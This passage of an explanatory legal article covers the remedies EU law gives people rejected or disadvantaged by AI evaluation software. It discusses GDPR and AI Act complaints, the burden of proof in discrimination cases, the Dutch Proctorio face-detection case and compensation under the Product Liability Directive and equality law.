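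A complaint under the GDPR gives an evaluated person more rights than one under the AI Act. The data protection authority must investigate as far as appropriate, and she can go to court if it doesn't tell her about the progress or outcome within three months. If an employer refuses to disclose her score, the GDPR complaint is the better route. The AI Act complaint is better suited to faults in the product, such as missing bias tests, but she will rarely know about these.

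### Proving discrimination

EU equality law makes discrimination easier to prove by dividing the burden of proof. The applicant first has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that there was none. This helps applicants evaluated by software, because the employer and the software's provider hold nearly all the evidence.

The first step is still difficult for someone who knows only her own result. In *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), a German company had twice rejected a Russian-born engineer without an interview and wouldn't tell her whether it had hired someone else. The Court held that she had no right to this information, but that a refusal to disclose anything could count towards a presumption of discrimination. Article 86 should strengthen this argument when an employer withholds an explanation that it legally owes.

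In *Danfoss* (C-109/88, 1989), employees couldn't tell how their employer calculated pay supplements. The Court held that if women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its system didn't discriminate. By analogy, if a ranker that nobody can explain shortlists far fewer women than men, the employer should have to justify it. But the applicant still needs the shortlisting rates to show the difference.

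An equality body may be able to get the records that providers and deployers keep under the AI Act. Under the amended Article 77, national bodies that enforce fundamental rights can request any of this information or documentation if they need it for their work. These requests now go through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the files from the provider or deployer where necessary and without undue delay. The equality body therefore doesn't have to find out who holds which files, but it depends on how quickly that authority acts. It can still ask a company directly if another law gives it that power.

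If the documents aren't enough, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. For the CV ranker, the test could compare the rankings of paired CVs that differ only in a career gap, which would be far better evidence than one woman's rejection. The applicant can't request such a test herself, and Article 77 doesn't let her see the files, so her case depends heavily on whether the equality body takes it up.

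### The Dutch proctoring case

A case at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam shows how the two steps work. During the pandemic, the university used Proctorio to supervise online exams. Robin Pocornie, a Black student, said that the software repeatedly failed to detect her face and that she had to shine a lamp on herself to take her exams. She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

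In December 2022, the Institute decided that she had established a presumption of indirect discrimination. She had no access to the software's code and no figures on other students. She relied on her own experience and on research showing that face detection generally works worse on darker skin. The university then had to prove that its use of the software hadn't discriminated against her.

In October 2023, the Institute ruled that the university had not discriminated by using the software. The university had submitted data from the exams, and the Institute did not find that the student's skin colour had caused the problems. However, it criticised the university for handling her complaint carelessly.

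The interim ruling shows that a plausible account and published research can be enough to shift the burden of proof. After that, much depends on data that only the other side has, as the final ruling shows. A student can describe what she saw on her screen, but she can't easily check an analysis of log files or compare her sessions with a thousand others. That ruling also concerns only one student's exams, so it doesn't establish that the software works equally well for everyone.

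The AI Act would have helped her only in part. Exam proctoring is high-risk, so the university would have to tell students about the system and keep its logs. But the European Commission would exempt a separate tool that only checks students' identity by facial recognition, although such a tool can also fail on darker skin. If she passed the exam, Article 86 wouldn't apply because there would be no adverse decision to explain, even though having to take the exam with a lamp in her face would have harmed her.

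### Compensation

The AI Act doesn't give individuals a right to compensation. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI liability directive to go with it. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

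The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault, but only for death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. Its recitals state that discrimination, privacy infringements and purely financial losses don't by themselves lead to liability. The applicant therefore can't use it to claim the salary she would have earned.

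A rejected applicant has better prospects of compensation under the GDPR, which covers both financial and non-material damage from a breach, and under equality law. Directive 2006/54/EC prohibits an upper limit on compensation for sex discrimination unless the employer proves that the applicant lost only the chance to have her application considered. Germany sets this limit at three months' salary for applicants who wouldn't have got the job even without discrimination. If 600 people apply for one post, most victims of a biased ranking system will fall into that category.

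German law also gives applicants only two months to make a claim, normally counted from the rejection. An employer has one month to answer a request for data under the GDPR and can extend this by two more in complex cases, so the explanation may arrive after the deadline. In *Bulicke* (C-246/09, 2010), the Court of Justice accepted the two-month limit provided it doesn't start before the person knows of the alleged discrimination. The applicant could argue that she learned of it only when she read that the gap had cost her 16 points. The employer could reply that she should have suspected it earlier, so it would be safer to file her claim within two months of the rejection, even if she hasn't received the explanation.
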